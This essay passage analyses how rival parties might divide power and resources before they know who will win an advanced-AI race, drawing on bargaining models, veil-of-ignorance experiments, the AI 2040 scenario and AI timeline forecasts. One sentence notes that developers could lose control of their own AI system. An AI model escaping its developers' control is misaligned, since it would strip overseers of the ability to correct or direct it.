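With square-root values, an even gamble is worth as much to each side as a sure 25 units, so A's share can lie anywhere between 25 and 75. If the odds become 60 to 40 in A's favour, the gamble is worth as much as a sure 36 units to A and a sure 16 to B, so A's share can lie between 36 and 84. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p*, A's share can range from *p*² to 1 − (1 − *p*)² of the prize. The midpoint of this range is *p* and its width is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the range narrows as the winner becomes easier to predict. At 90 per cent, it runs from 81 to 99.

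With proportional values and a costless contest, the only division both sides will accept at 60 to 40 odds gives A exactly 60 units. If fighting would cost each side 10 units, as in the original example, the acceptable range for A's share is 40–60 at even odds and 50–70 at 60 to 40. At 60 to 40, an equal split is the least A will accept, so any further rise in A's chances rules it out.

A and B could also agree on a guaranteed minimum for the loser and let the winner take the rest. With square-root values, the main options compare as follows.

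| Deal | Worth to each side at even odds | Highest chance of winning at which A still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 7.07 | 71 per cent |
| Loser gets 20 units | 6.71 | 81 per cent |
| Loser gets 5 units | 5.99 | 90 per cent |
| Winner takes all | 5.00 | – |

A guarantee of 20 units gives more than four-fifths of the benefit of an equal split, and A's reason to sign it lasts longer. Parties who expect to learn soon who is stronger might therefore do better seeking a modest guarantee than an equal share.

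### What people choose behind a veil

Most people also chose a guaranteed minimum when researchers put them behind something like a veil of ignorance. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports 98 experiments with groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Most groups had to agree on a principle for dividing income before the members learned what they would earn. They could choose to maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

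Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78 per cent chose the highest average with a floor. Ten groups chose the highest average alone, and only one chose Rawls's difference principle. The students wanted both to keep people out of poverty and to reward work. Only seven of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous failed to agree, all in Warsaw, where the organisers stopped the discussion after five minutes.

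The groups found it harder to agree on numbers. The average floor ranged from about $10,000 to $11,300 a year at the North American universities and was nearly $20,000 in Warsaw. The students still knew their own talents and ambitions, and one said he planned to make "a hell of a lot of money". Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that differences in background did not predict which principle a group chose, but students bargaining over small payments had little reason to hold out.

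Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, ran seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants considered what they would want if they did not know which of the people affected they would be, before judging the dilemma itself. The dilemmas concerned a classic philosophical case, medical care, self-driving cars and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. In each, these participants were more likely than the others to favour the greater good. Huang and colleagues found that practice with probabilities or with taking another person's perspective could not explain the effect.

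In the philosophical case, pushing one person off a footbridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if the person is pushed. Rawls's rule gives no guidance, because the worst-off person dies either way. The result therefore doesn't rule out people protecting the worst off in disputes over income.

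Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a choice in which the two aims conflict. In five online studies, 2,508 people joined a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant. Some players had much better fields than others. Participants decided whether the assistant should help those with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best. Only some participants knew their own field when they chose.

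In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. The odds were 2.6 times as high in the second study, which had 890 participants. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth, where the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B". In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice predicted that choice far better than attitude to risk did.

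The researchers then lifted the veil, gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited from it, would now have lost by choosing it again. In this group, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position from the start. Only about three in ten people kept to the other principle when they would lose by it, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil.

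That is encouraging for agreements made under uncertainty, but the comparison probably overstates the effect of the veil. Many of those who knew they had a poor field may have chosen to help the worst-off only because they themselves would benefit, so we would expect them to switch. The second round was also hypothetical. Even so, about a third of the veiled group abandoned their principle, and a settlement between two post-AI parties would fail if either one did the same.

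None of these experiments tests whether someone who has won real power will hand part of it over. The participants had no armies, the researchers controlled the payments, and nobody had to leave resources to people whose values they found abhorrent.

### The case for bargaining early

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that compromise between moral views is the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential value. They doubt that people will agree on ethics, even with superintelligent advisers, because people would start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways. They expect trade to work better, since one group may care about resources now and another about resources in a million years, or one may accept risks that another wants to avoid. Groups may even share the same resources. For example,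 people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create a society with plenty of both.

A minority could gain a lot from such trades. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and improving it is cheap, the few who do care could pay the others to improve it. But this works only if the minority has something to offer. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a small ruling group may include nobody with the right values, and that a majority could ban what a minority cares about most.

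The timing of a bargain can change its terms. People who would now be content with a modest amount may want far more once they are rich, because extra resources will then serve only aims that can never be fully satisfied.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A values its first unit at 1,000 and each later unit at 1, while B values every unit at 1. If both would get nothing without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution gives A one unit and B the other 99. Each then gets more than nine-tenths of the value it would get from having all 100. If A already owns its first unit when they bargain, the same method splits the remaining 99 equally, so B does much better from the early deal. A accepts that deal only because it fears getting nothing, and would wait if it were sure of getting its first unit anyway.

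Early bargaining could also help prevent extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a legal system that could prevent it would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. But a party that doesn't know whether it will be making extortionate threats or receiving them has a reason to ban them. A party whose values are hard to threaten has less reason to do so, however weak it expects to be.

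### Proposals to divide the future

*Carving up the future* recounts how Spain and Portugal partitioned the lands outside Christian rule within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They had no maps of the Americas and did not know that Columbus had reached a new continent. They knew less about what they were dividing than about their relative strength, which they had tested in a war less than twenty years earlier. The case shows that rivals can divide something before they know what it contains, but not that they can do so without having fought.

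The most detailed recent proposal for post-AI parties is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 of what the group thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the two governments verify the deal and spend about a decade making AI safe and spreading its power widely. The plan would extend the period in which nobody has won and make an outright win less likely.

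The delay would not protect everyone's bargaining position equally. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments might still not know which of them will be stronger, but most workers would already have lost the leverage their labour gives them.

The scenario also includes a plan for resources in space. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that this plan turns the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent property rights, with some people buying up other people's galaxies. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance probably wouldn't accept that starting point, but people who already know they are rich might well insist on it, and a settlement may require their consent.

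### How long the uncertainty could last

Current forecasts suggest that negotiators may have little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo's previous forecast, the earliest in the group, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. If the new forecast is right, parties that start negotiating in December 2026 might have about a year, less time than Spain and Portugal took to agree on a line, before the balance of power begins to change much faster.

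These forecasters have been too early before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had reached about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. If the new forecast were wrong by the same proportion, a 12-month wait would become 16 to 18 months. But the new forecast draws on newer evidence, so it may not be wrong by as much.

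The arrival of such a system would not by itself show who will be strong. A government could seize the leading company's computers, rivals could catch up, or the developers could lose control of their own system. Uncertainty about power could therefore last past the forecast date. It could also end sooner, because evidence that time is short can also indicate who is ahead. Lifland and colleagues, for example, rely on an estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

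### When one side already expects to win

A side that expects to win will ask for more or refuse to sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes this objection to the plan for a long delay. China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Terms that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman adds that verification can't make a settlement possible if one side finds the division unacceptable. Slowing down might preserve uncertainty about who will win, but both governments would have to agree to it while they were still uncertain.

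Private knowledge can make agreement harder. Suppose A knows its chance of winning, while B thinks every chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If value is proportional to resources and a contest uses up none of them, A will sign an equal split only if its chance is 50 per cent or less. As in Fey and Ramsay's dice game, A's willingness to sign is therefore evidence that the deal is bad for B. B can infer that A's chance averages 25 per cent and its own averages 75 per cent, so B refuses.

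With square-root values, A signs whenever its chance of winning is at most 71 per cent. Across the cases in which A signs, its chance averages 35 per cent, so B's averages about 65 per cent. Gambling is then worth 6.5 to B and an equal split is worth 7.07, so B signs too. Parties who strongly prefer a sure share can therefore settle even when one of them knows more than the other. Parties who value every galaxy equally would need another reason to settle, either that it avoids large losses from fighting or that they want different things.

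### People who are not at the table

Those who settle early leave out anyone who can't yet bargain. The peoples of the Americas had no say in the treaty between Spain and Portugal, and France, England and the Netherlands later ignored it. A division of space between two governments could exclude other countries, future generations and AI systems that do not yet exist. Some of those left out may become strong enough to overturn the deal, but others may never have any power. A dictator with permanent rights over a share of space might rule vast numbers of people who had no part in granting those rights.

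Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much past moral progress came from groups who protested on their own behalf. But developers could design digital minds never to complain, whatever their condition. An agreement made before anyone knows who will hold power would not protect such minds unless someone in the negotiations spoke for them. The parties could set aside resources for newcomers and agree on minimum standards of treatment that apply everywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since the others would give up little.

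Vague terms are also a problem, because the parties can later disagree about what they agreed to. Spain and Portugal set their line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, but did not say which island to measure from and had no reliable way to find longitude at sea. They later disagreed about the Moluccas, the spice islands on the other side of the world, until Portugal paid Spain to give up its claim in 1529. An agreement to share "the benefits of AI" would leave much more to argue about. Precise terms would prevent some of these disputes, but would also make it easier for each side to see whether it was likely to gain or lose. A formula, such as a fixed fraction of all energy from stars, would be fairly precise without showing in advance who would have to give up a share.

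### Keeping the promise afterwards

Once A has won, it no longer needs insurance against losing. This is the familiar commitment problem, but a smaller promise is less tempting to break. With square-root values, a winner that keeps all 100 units instead of half gains 2.93 in value. If it owes the loser only 5 units, it gains 0.25 by keeping them, while the loser loses 2.24. A small penalty or a modest wish to be fair could protect the smaller guarantee. A winner that values every unit equally still gains by refusing to hand over 5 units, but only a tenth as much as by refusing to hand over 50.

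Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible. But the parties need to sign before they know who will be stronger, and the technology to enforce the contract may arrive only once one of them is ahead. They could promise to adopt binding enforcement as soon as it exists, but the leader might break that promise too.

Some terms would also be hard to check. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes a hypothetical deal in which someone on Earth creates blissful minds for a partner in the Andromeda galaxy, who runs copies of him in return. From a distance, computers doing either job might look much the same. A border would be easier to monitor than a promise about how each side will use its territory.

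The parties could instead transfer some power while they are still uncertain who will be stronger. If each gave the other shares in its AI companies, or control over some of its computers, the eventual loser would already hold part of what the agreement guarantees it. The winner could still take these assets back, but it would have to use force instead of just refusing to hand over what it had promised.
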